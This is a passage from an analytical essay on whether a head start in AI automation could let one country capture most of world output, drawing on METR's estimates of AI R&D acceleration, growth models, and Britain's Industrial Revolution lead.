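Data from inside the companies suggest a larger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For the best models in September 2026, the forecasts implied that AI could do tasks of almost 27 hours with 80 percent reliability, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, so the two sets of numbers do not measure quite the same thing. But with a gap of more than a hundredfold, it would be a mistake to treat benchmark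 horizons as a direct measure of how much research AI can take over.

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

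METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that competitors wouldn't see it.

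In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took the findings as a sign that AI could be running its own development within a year. He called this a naive extrapolation but saw no clear bottleneck. A doubled pace is not enough to establish that conclusion, however, because handing part of the research to AI would give a company a one-off increase in speed whether r was above or below 1. The two cases differ in whether each further improvement arrives sooner than the last, and one year of data can hardly show that. The speed-up may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training.

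Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) came to a different conclusion about Google DeepMind's own work, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved. The two findings are compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research just to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be supplying the extra research without yet speeding up progress.

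## How does a head start become a larger share of world output?

A country that automates first gains a larger share of world output while growth is speeding up, because it is further into the acceleration and so grows faster than the countries behind it. If every country automated on the same day and then grew at the same rate, their shares would stay the same.

### When larger economies grow faster

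Davidson's central argument uses his hyperbolic equation, in which a country's growth rate is a constant, k, times its current output. Suppose two countries neither trade nor learn from each other. One has an output of 1.5, the other has 1, and k is 0.02, so they start by growing at 3 and 2 percent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
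| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3% | 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.75 | 7.5% | 1.7 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 15 | 30% | 2.5 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 150 | 300% | 2.9 | 5.9% | 98% |

If both had kept growing at the same steady rate, the leader would still have 60 percent. If each had kept its own starting rate, the leader would have had about 67 percent after 30 years. The rest of the increase comes from accelerating growth, mostly late in the period. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite after 33 years and four months, so its share rises fastest where the equation is least believable. The leader must be growing at 48 percent a year to pass 90 percent of the total. When it passes 99 percent, its output will double again in about a month.

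The starting ratio of 1.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of American to Chinese output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, though, China's economy is about a third larger than America's, and the same equation predicts that China would pull away. The equation does not include the quality of a country's AI. The larger economy pulls ahead, so the result depends on how one measures size.

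Size could help a country grow faster because developing a better robot costs about the same whether the country builds a thousand or a million, so a large economy can pay for more research and get more out of each result. But if firms in larger and smaller countries can use each other's designs, both countries benefit from the combined research and the larger one gains no advantage from its size. Forethought similarly argues that among countries that trade extensively, the size of the whole trading bloc matters, which is why Davidson thinks a country would need more than half of world output to pull away on its own.

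### A fixed lead in time

The two economies in the table follow the same curve, with the follower about 17 years behind. The follower's output reaches 1.5 in year 17 and 15 in year 47. The lead stays at about 17 years, but the leader's output grows by an ever larger factor over that interval.

In Forethought's simpler version, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's 3 percent growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. It will then produce 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

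*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares a head start to a lead in a bicycle race. When the riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even if nobody pedals harder. Two riders who are 30 seconds apart are 250 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour and 500 metres apart at 60.

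If growth stops accelerating well short of infinity, the lead in years and the maximum growth rate determine the final shares. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how growth in AI capability could stop accelerating. If each round of improvement needs some minimum amount of time, superexponential growth settles into very fast exponential growth, and absolute limits later end that too. Suppose something similar caps growth in the example above. The leader reaches the maximum rate first, the follower reaches it 17 years later, and their shares stay constant from then on. The leader ends up with 84 percent of the total if the maximum is 10 percent a year, 95 percent if it is 18 percent, and 99 percent if it is 30 percent.

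If the lead is 17 years, the argument holds even when growth is far from a singularity. But that lead comes entirely from the difference in size between the two economies. Nobody has shown that a 50 percent larger economy puts a country 17 years ahead in automation, and one rival power might lead another in AI by only months.

### What ten years of delay would do

In an August 2026 note, Latham-Proença models the delay by assuming that a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Machine costs in the model fall at the same rate everywhere, but they have further to fall before automation saves money in countries where wages are low, loans are expensive or the electricity supply is unreliable. If a country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times the leader's, and machine costs halve every three years, the country automates each task about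 ten years later, because a tenfold fall in costs takes a little over three halvings.

Call this delay D, and let B be the extra growth that automation eventually brings. The leader receives the boost first, and the follower receives the same boost D years later. At any moment, the follower is missing only what the leader has gained from the boost in the last D years. Once the boost has reached its full size in both places, they grow at the same rate again, and the leader's output relative to the follower's has risen by a factor of

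e^(BD)

where e is about 2.718. His central case has growth rising from 2 to 18 percent over 15 years, so B is 16 percentage points, or 0.16. He sets D at ten years, partly on the basis of how long earlier technologies took to spread to poor countries. BD is then 1.6, and the factor is 4.95.

Applied to the United States, with the whole rest of the world ten years behind, his equations give the following path.

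| Years since the takeoff began | US growth rate | Growth rate elsewhere | Rise in the ratio of US output to the rest | US share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | none | 25% |
| 10 | 12% | 2% | 1.4 times | 32% |
| 15 | 18% | 4% | 2.7 times | 47% |
| 20 | 18% | 12% | 4.4 times | 59% |
| 25 | 18% | 18% | 4.95 times | 62% |

The gap opens slowly, because automation has to spread through the leader's economy before it adds much to growth. The American share of world output rises by only 7 percentage points in the first ten years, even though no other country has begun. It keeps rising for ten years after the American takeoff ends, while the other countries are still going through theirs.

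The American share would be much smaller if automation were less complete. If machines took over only 75 percent of the tasks that people still do, the share would settle at about 48 percent, and if they took over half, at 37 percent. In either case, even a ten-year lead over the whole world would not give the United States a majority.

But Latham-Proença built the model for poor countries, and he counts China among the leaders. The model compares a developing economy's path with and without the delay. Coefficient Giving opens with an example of the kind of gap he has in mind. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although Mali eventually got much of the technology of the Industrial Revolution.

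If we extend the model to rival powers, most of the reasons for the delay no longer apply. China has plenty of factories, engineers and electricity. Germany and Japan have high wages, so their firms would gain about as much from replacing workers as American firms would. If these countries lagged, it would be because they lacked good enough AI or couldn't build the machines quickly, and the model doesn't estimate how long either problem would last.

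Using the model as he intended gives a much smaller American gain. The developing countries he has in mind, with 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200, produce about a fifth of world output. If they fell ten years behind while the United States, China and the other richer economies all automated together, the American share would rise only from 25 to about 30 percent. The leading group would produce about 95 percent of world output, but no single country would dominate.

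The delay may also shrink if automation goes faster. In this model, falling machine costs drive the takeoff and also determine the delay. If they halved every year instead of every three, a tenfold disadvantage would set a country back 3.3 years instead of ten. With the same 16-point boost, the factor would fall from 4.95 to 1.7 and the final American share from 62 to 36 percent. Latham-Proença acknowledges that combining a fast takeoff with a long delay strains the model. The model also leaves out trade, investment between countries and exchange rates, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.

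### A lead of six months

If the United States were six months ahead, a 16-point boost to growth would multiply the ratio of its output to everyone else's by 1.08. Its share of world output would rise from 25 to just under 27 percent. A short lead would increase that share much more if growth were much faster, as the table shows. The table gives the American share after followers reach the same growth rate, assuming that the lead stays the same length throughout.

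| Time for US output to double relative to the rest | Six-month lead | Two-year lead | Ten-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 years (a 16-point boost) | 27% | 31% | 62% |
| 20 months | 29% | 43% | 96% |
| 1 year | 32% | 57% | over 99% |
| 38 days | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

A 90 percent share of world output requires the ratio to rise 27-fold, which is nearly five doublings. To do that in six months, the ratio would have to double about every 38 days.

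*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could double. It starts from American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together using 2017 production methods. In this model, output doubled about once a year. Doubling took 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of what it made, and closer to two years if it gave up fossil fuels.

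These figures are for an economy that already has its robots. When Binder simulated the transition from today's economy, electricity generation took about four years to double the first time and two more years to double again. A six-month lead at the start of such a build-out would gain a country very little unless it lasted for years, until growth was fast.

The essay *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates about one doubling a year with current physical technology and automated mental work. It predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, raising physical output tenfold within a few years. In a later stage, machines far smaller than today's robots would do the building. Doubling every 38 days is almost ten times faster than the yearly rate, so it probably belongs to that last stage. Forethought finds it plausible that an economy at the limits of technology could double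 in weeks, but there is no production data to test this. With yearly doubling, which has some data behind it, a country would need a lead of a little over a year and a half to reach half of world output and almost five years to reach 90 percent.

### Whether the lead stays the same length

All of these calculations hold the lead fixed in years. Kokotajlo made the same assumption in 2019, when he argued that a lead of four months to three years could be enough for world domination if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he later withdrew a central part of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

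Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and followers gain 100 new ideas a year. The leader is a year ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and followers gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that nobody else has.

Whether a leading project keeps its lead in time depends on where its progress comes from. In Kokotajlo's model, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's stock of secrets grows along with the pace of progress, and its lead in time stays constant. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. At full speed they are still three seconds apart, but the distance between them is greater. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from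 public discoveries, its lead in time shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars so that the distance between them grew only slightly as they sped up.

This is a serious problem for the claim that faster growth favours the leader. If the lead shortens in proportion as the growth boost rises, BD stays the same. A 160-point boost with a one-year lead gives the same factor of 4.95 as a 16-point boost with a ten-year lead. Acceleration would then bring the outcome sooner without increasing the leader's final share.

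Some of the ways ideas leak, such as people changing jobs or talking to each other, may not speed up as much as research does. When a reader raised this, Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough. He still thought his original argument had been overturned, and that the more widely progress was distributed, the harder it would be for anyone to pull far ahead.

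Timing matters too, because software will probably stop improving rapidly before factories stop multiplying. Once followers have AI about as good as the leader's, the side with more machines has the advantage. Davidson considered the case of a single company that leads in AI. If the rest of the world catches up in AI while it still owns most of the physical capital, the next doubling of its machines will add more than the company has ever built. It will also learn more from building them, so its machines will improve faster. He conceded that a company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built, which would improve its chances. The same reasoning suggests that a country has to turn its lead in AI into a lead in factories before others catch up in AI.

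### What happens when growth levels off

Latham-Proença stops his calculation in year 25, when followers receive the full boost. He sees four possible futures after that, which he calls the plateau, the fade, the singularity and the convergence. They have very different consequences for a leader that has reached 62 percent of world output.

In the plateau, every country grows at 18 percent a year and shares of world output stop changing. Nothing in the model closes the gap, so a temporary delay leads to a permanent difference in size. This holds only if both sides invest the same share of their output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they can keep consumption down and reinvest more, or because they care less about environmental rules. With the machines in Korinek and Suh's model, a country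 that invested 70 percent of its output would grow at 25 percent a year, against 18 percent for one that invested 56 percent. At those rates, it would catch up with an economy five times its size in about 23 years.

Investors could also upset the plateau by moving their money. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider someone who owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and starts putting all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent a year, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 percent, this would happen within a year. High returns would let a leader attract foreign capital quickly, but a follower with lower taxes could draw it away just as fast.

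In the fade scenario, the boost is temporary. Followers still have it after the leader has slowed down, so they grow faster than the leader for a while and the gap closes. With a ten-year delay, the United States would produce most of world output for a time, but its share would be back at 25 percent ten years after its boost ended.

Forethought expects something similar at the limits of technology. A leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually run out of discoveries to make, and the others would catch up by making or copying the same ones. Its lead would become permanent only if it had meanwhile taken resources that nobody owned yet. The main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. If countries claimed this energy in proportion to their economies, a leader with 90 percent of world output would get 90 percent of it and stay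 ahead even after others had matched its technology. Davidson considers it plausible that a leader with 60 percent could also get more than its share by arriving first, but leaves the question open.

The singularity is the future closest to Davidson's hyperbolic curve. The boost keeps growing, so the gap does too, unless the delay shrinks just as fast. Coefficient Giving doesn't try to predict the outcome. The leader might be able to set the rules for everyone else, or everything might be so abundant that differences in income stop mattering. If a minimum time for each round of improvement eventually stops the acceleration, this future becomes a plateau with a much wider gap.

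In the convergence scenario, followers grow faster than the leader while growth is still high everywhere. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come from nonrival ideas, which any number of people can use at once, and followers to be able to copy those ideas freely. If growth comes mainly from robots and power plants, followers have to buy or build them, which takes money and time.

Trammell and Patel give another reason to doubt that convergence would happen by default. Poor countries have been able to catch up because they have many workers with little equipment, so each imported machine adds a lot to output. When machines no longer need workers, an extra machine adds no more in a poor country than in a rich one. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person each country started with. The argument applies to rival powers as well as poor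 countries, but it rules out only catch-up that depends on workers who lack equipment. A follower could still close the gap by investing more or by obtaining better designs than it could have developed alone.

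## How large was Britain's industrial lead, and how long did it last?

At its height, Britain made almost a quarter of the world's manufactured goods but only about 9 percent of the world's total output. It was the largest manufacturing country from about 1860 until around 1890, but it never had the largest economy. Britain is still the usual precedent for a country pulling ahead with new machines, and Davidson relies on it when he guesses how far ahead an AI leader might get.

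The best-known manufacturing figures come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. The table combines those in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*.

| Share of world manufacturing | Britain | United States | China and India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1750 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 57.3% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 53.0% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 47.4% |
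| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 28.3% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 5.0% |

Britain's share rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. The Asian shares collapsed over the same period, partly because Western industry grew much faster and partly because cheaper transport let factories supply customers on other continents.

Britain was most dominant in the industries that used the new machines. By the 1850s its factories supplied about two thirds of world output in what Bairoch called the "new technology industries" (quoted in Harley 2013, *British and European industrialization*). Britain also had 43 percent of world manufactured exports in both 1850 and 1875. But the new industries were a small part of its economy. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of British workers, fewer than domestic service and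 distribution.

Estimates of total output therefore show a much smaller lead. Maddison's (2003) estimates, in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, are at purchasing power parity.

| Share of world output | Britain | United States | Germany | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 24.4% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
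| 1870 | 9.0% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

In 1870 China's economy was still almost twice the size of Britain's, and India's was about a third larger than Britain's even though Britain ruled India. Britain evidently did not need to dominate the world economy to hold political power on that scale.

A large economy did not guarantee fast growth either. China produced a third of world output in 1820, and over the next 50 years its output fell by about a sixth. According to Davidson's equation, in which larger economies grow faster, China should have outgrown Britain, although he means the equation for economies that have automated.

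### How far to trust the figures

All the early numbers are rough. Maddison warned that his estimates for years before 1820 involved more conjecture than those for later years. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) describes much of Maddison's data for the years before 1870 as "guesstimation".

Even British and American incomes in 1820 are in dispute. Maddison put British income per head 36 percent above the American level, while the economic historian Leandro Prados put it slightly below. Maddison considered Prados's method too shaky to seriously challenge his own estimate. If Prados was right about Britain and nothing else in the table changed, Britain's share of world output in 1820 would be about 3.8 percent instead of 5.2. The estimates also depend on which year's prices are used, though tests reported by the economic historian Jutta Bolt suggest that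 Maddison's choice of 1990 prices is probably the best compromise for historical work.

Maddison advised taking Bairoch's estimates of Asian national income "with a pinch of salt", because Bairoch often cited "personal estimates" that he never published. If Bairoch's manufacturing figures have the same weakness, it matters most for 1750, when China and India made up more than half of world manufacturing output. If their true output that year was a quarter lower than he thought, Britain's share would have risen about tenfold by 1880 instead of twelvefold. So the exact multiples are unreliable, but only much larger errors would change the overall pattern.

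### What the eightfold rise includes

Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900, according to a footnote to Forethought's essay. Davidson credits this eightfold rise to the Industrial Revolution, but by Maddison's figures, the share had already reached two and a half times its 1500 level by 1700, almost 70 years before James Watt patented his improved steam engine. It then grew by a factor of 3.1 between 1700 and 1870.

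About half of that later increase came from population, as Britain's share of the world's people rose from 1.4 percent in 1700 to 2.5 percent in 1870. The rest came from British income per head rising faster than the world average.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of dates. Davidson multiplies the present ratio of American output to everyone else's by the British figure, and the table does the same with other periods. Davidson's starting figure of 25 percent for the United States uses market exchange rates, but Maddison measured Britain's share at purchasing power parity, so the table also gives results at purchasing power parity.

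| British precedent | Multiple | US share, starting from 25% (market rates) | US share, starting from 14.6% (purchasing power parity) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output, 1500 to 1900 | 8 | 73% | 58% |
| Output, 1700 to 1870 | 3.1 | 51% | 35% |
| Output, 1820 to 1870 | 1.7 | 36% | 23% |
| Manufacturing, 1750 to 1880 | 12 | 80% | 67% |

If the US share of world output grew by the same multiple as Britain's did from 1700 to 1870, it would barely reach the half that Davidson's argument requires at market rates, and would fall well short at purchasing power parity. The multiple for British manufacturing would put the US well past half on either measure, but manufacturing was only one part of the British economy. One country's history can't settle which multiple is right, but "about 70 percent" looks like the high end of what British output supports.

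### A slow revolution

British growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) estimates that output per head grew 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate at which it takes about 145 years to double. This was still faster than the 0.13 percent a year of the previous six centuries.

Crafts puts growth in Britain's total output at 1.2 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, 1.7 percent between 1800 and 1830, and 2.3 percent between 1830 and 1860. Because the population was also growing, output per head rose by only 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year until 1830 and by 0.9 percent after that.

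Older histories described a much more sudden take-off, partly because of how economists filled gaps in the data. Harley found that a widely used index of industrial production had no figures for a group of industries about as large in total as cotton textiles. The index implicitly assumed that they had all grown as fast as cotton, which grew exceptionally quickly. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, shows that later corrections cut the estimate of annual productivity growth between 1801 and 1830 from 1.3 percent to 0.19 percent. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined.

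Steam power shows why famous inventions had so little effect on overall growth at first. Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but British industry still got more power from water than from steam until about 1830. Early engines burned a great deal of coal, and the more efficient high-pressure engines were not widely used until the second half of the nineteenth century. Steam added 0.02 percentage points or less to yearly productivity growth before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870.

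Britain also invested little. Between 1801 and 1831, it invested less than 7 percent of national output, with only 1.3 percent going to equipment. In Korinek and Suh's model of an automated economy, households invest 56 percent.

Britain grew slowly, and Broadberry attributes its lead more to avoiding setbacks than to a burst of rapid growth. He finds that Britain had fewer and milder periods of falling income than other countries. Italy and Spain also had spells of growth, but then lost much of what they had gained. Britain tended to keep its gains, so each new spell of growth started from a higher level.

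### Why copying took so long

Before reliable technical manuals existed, the surest way to obtain a technique was to hire someone who knew it. In 1719 Parliament banned craftsmen from emigrating to rival countries and set penalties for anyone who tried to recruit them, according to an extract published by Grove Atlantic. At first the main worry was losing ironfounders and watchmakers. After 1750 the main worry was losing textile workers, and Parliament also banned the export of tools and machinery.

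Foreign governments recruited British workers anyway. *On Early Technology Transfer*, from the European industrial heritage network ERIH, describes how John Holker, who was born near Manchester, worked for the French government for several decades. He collected tools and samples, found out how English industries worked and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France.

Machinery was smuggled out of Britain as well. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports, with insurance available. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement. He found that between 1780 and 1843 the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. Parliament lifted the ban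 on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

The long British lead is therefore weak evidence that bans work. Other countries had a better reason not to copy the machines, since many would have lost money by doing so. The spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one worker spin many threads at once, saved labour, so it was worth more where wages were high. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that buying one in the 1770s would have returned 38 percent a year in England and 2.5 percent in France, and would have lost money in India. Wages explain only part of the difference between England and France. By Crafts's calculations, a jenny at the English price would have returned 24 percent even at French wages, but jennies cost much more in France.

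Latham-Proença's model of automation is based on the same comparison of costs, which also explains why the delay ended. British engineers kept improving their machines until the machines were worth using in countries with cheaper labour and more expensive coal, and this removed the main obstacle to foreign competition.

America was different because wages there were high. In Philadelphia, a jenny would have returned almost 30 percent a year, so manufacturers had good reason to get around the bans. In an earlier article, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy found that American manufacturers acquired British technology selectively. Markets, technical difficulties and efforts to help or hinder the transfer affected what they adopted and when.

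Britain kept its lead in some industries even after other countries had the machines. Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, had about 46 percent of the world's spindles in 1850 and still had that share in 1903. By then the technology was known everywhere, and Lancashire's wages were six times those in Japan and nine times those in China. Crafts credits Lancashire's concentration of suppliers, experienced workers and marketing expertise, which was much harder to copy than a machine. A country can evidently keep an industry for decades after losing its technical secrets, if it has built up advantages like these.

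### How the United States and Germany overtook Britain

Britain lost its lead mainly because other countries sped up. By Maddison's figures, British output grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870 and 1.9 percent from 1870 to 1913. World growth more than doubled between those periods, from 0.9 to 2.1 percent a year. After 1870 the American economy grew by 3.9 percent a year and the German economy by 2.8 percent.

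When other countries overtook Britain depends on the measure. The United States almost matched Britain's total output by 1870, and by 1913 its economy was 2.3 times as large. It passed Britain in manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and in income per head around the beginning of the twentieth century. Germany's total output was slightly larger than Britain's by 1913, but its output per worker did not pass Britain's until sometime between 1950 and 1973.

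More than half of American economic growth between 1870 and 1913 came from population growth. The US population rose from 40 to 98 million, while Britain's rose from 31 to 46 million. Productivity gains in British factories could hardly have made up for that difference while production depended on workers.

British industry was also less exceptional in productivity than Britain's share of manufacturing suggests. In 1871, German manufacturing workers produced 93 percent as much as British ones, although Germany's output per worker across the whole economy was only 60 percent of Britain's. American industry was already more productive than British industry by 1870. Britain led in overall output per worker largely because its farms were productive and employed few people. Farming employed 22 percent of British workers in 1871, compared with about half in the United States and Germany.

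Those countries could raise their average output by moving workers from farms to better-paid jobs, which Britain had mostly done already. Broadberry finds that this shift and improvements in services better explain how they overtook Britain than changes in relative manufacturing productivity do. British services fell behind partly because they faced little foreign competition, which allowed inefficient firms to survive.

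Britain could not easily copy the methods of the United States, its successor as industrial leader. American factories used large amounts of raw materials and produced long runs of identical goods, which suited a big country with abundant resources. European markets were smaller, and their customers were less willing to buy standard products. Meanwhile, American productivity growth rose from 0.4 percent a year between 1855 and 1890 to 1.3 percent a year between 1890 and 1905.

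Some of Britain's relative decline was probably beyond any government's control. *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (Crafts, 2020) concludes that Britain's slower growth was largely unavoidable, although its system for producing innovations had a serious weakness. The paper also finds that the growth of German industry and exports did only slight damage to British national income. Although Britain fell behind, its output per head was almost seven times as high in 2018 as in 1870.

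### Where the comparison with automation breaks down

Britain grew slightly faster than the rest of the world for a very long time. Between 1700 and 1870 its output rose 3.3-fold relative to the rest of the world's, an average growth gap of only 0.7 percentage points a year. With the 16-point gap in Latham-Proença's central case, a leader could make the same gain in seven and a half years. The British record suggests that a leader growing only a percentage point or two a year faster than its rivals needs them to stay behind for generations. It doesn't show whether a leader could keep a 16-point gap for seven and a half years.

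Today's rivals would probably not wait that long. French manufacturers had little reason to buy a spinning jenny, but firms in high-wage countries such as Germany and Japan would want capable robots as soon as they were available. Britain's history therefore probably overstates how long a leader would stay ahead today.

In other ways, Britain's example may understate how far AI could put one country ahead. The new machines of the Industrial Revolution barely changed most British jobs, whereas full automation would affect nearly every kind of work, including services. The twelvefold rise in Britain's share of world manufacturing might therefore be a better guide than the threefold rise in its share of world output. An automated economy could also expand its workforce by building more AI systems and robots. Britain needed more people to run more machines, and it lost ground to the United States,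 whose population was growing much faster.

Modern governments can also enforce trade restrictions far better than British customs officers could. The blog post on British export controls notes that even foreign companies now go out of their way to obey American restrictions because they fear the penalties.

In the comments on Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. Davidson agreed that spying would become much harder, but suspected that spies and hackers account for only a small part of the spread of technology. He thought selling new products and publishing results mattered more, and AI companies would still have strong commercial reasons to do both.

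## How do ideas cross borders, and how fast?

Among the largest rich economies, ideas have crossed borders fairly freely since the 1980s, and research in one country has usually raised productivity in the others. Poor countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but they still use them far less than rich countries do. The leader in AI would therefore probably find it easier to pull away from poor countries than from rivals such as Germany or Japan, unless it could stop its techniques from spreading.

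### Why a design is unlike a machine

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it stops others from using it, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A lathe is both. A space in a shopping centre car park is rival, but in practice it isn't excludable, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. A product design is nonrival, because any number of factories can use the same drawings at once.

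Designs are only partly excludable. A patent or secrecy can stop other firms from making the product, but researchers can still learn from it without paying the inventor. If designs were not excludable at all, private firms would have little reason to pay for research.

Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the drive again. Suppose 20,000 hours of design work would have produced a 30-megabyte drive. By doubling the design work as well as the factories and workers, the firm would triple the amount of storage it makes. If A stands for ideas, X for all the rival inputs and F for the output they produce together, then

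F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), but F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains why increasing returns to scale matter for growth. An extra computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which people don't have to divide among themselves.

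Romer contrasts designs, which many people can use at once, with skills such as the ability to add. A person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. AI weakens this distinction because an AI system's skills are in a file that anyone who has it can copy. A follower country that obtained the file would gain the skills of a whole workforce at once, but it would still need chips to run the copies, and a chip being used for one task is unavailable for others.

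### Ideas that stay at home and ideas that everyone shares

In Romer's model, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research. Suppose the leader has twice as many researchers as the follower, and its ideas grow by 4 percent a year while the follower's grow by 2 percent. If neither learns from the other, the leader's stock of ideas doubles relative to the follower's about every 35 years.

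If the two countries share all their ideas and never duplicate each other's work, ideas grow by 6 percent a year in both. One country may still be richer because it has more machines or better schools, but both grow at the same rate. Sharing helps the leader too, since its ideas would grow by only 4 percent a year without it. The leader would gain most on the follower by using the follower's discoveries while keeping its own secret. Its ideas would then grow by 6 percent a year and the follower's by 2 percent.

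In Romer's model, growth more than doubles when two identical countries integrate, because the larger market also draws a bigger share of skilled people into research. He concludes that a large population is no substitute for trade, since growth depends on how much human capital a country can draw on. If AI did the research, growth would depend on chips and good models in the same way.

These results depend on each researcher continuing to add the same percentage to the stock of ideas. If ideas get harder to find, isolation does less damage. Two isolated countries whose research efforts expand at the same pace would eventually grow equally fast, with the larger one ahead by a constant factor.

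Real economies fall between the two extremes. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (Gaspar and Osawa, 2025) models two regions and varies the share of useful knowledge that comes from inside a region. If more than half does, freer trade leads researchers and firms to gather in one region. If less than half does, they may gather at first but spread out again as trade becomes freer, because firms in the smaller region can use the larger one's ideas while facing less competition to innovate. The model assumes that researchers can move freely, which is more realistic for two regions of one country than for rival powers.

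### A simple equation for catching up

Economists often assume that a follower grows faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. A simple version is

follower's growth = h + c × (leader's productivity / follower's productivity − 1)

where h is the growth the follower would achieve by itself and c measures how quickly it can absorb the leader's techniques. If the leader is twice as productive, the term in brackets equals 1, so copying adds c to the follower's growth rate.

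Suppose two countries start with the same productivity, and the leader's then grows by 10 percent a year. Without copying, the follower's grows by 2 percent a year (h), and copying adds 0.2 percentage points (c) for each percent the leader is ahead. At first the follower has nothing to copy, so it grows by 2 percent. When the leader is 20 percent ahead, copying adds 4 points, and the follower grows by 6 percent. When the leader is 40 percent ahead, copying adds 8 points, both countries grow by 10 percent, and the gap stops widening.

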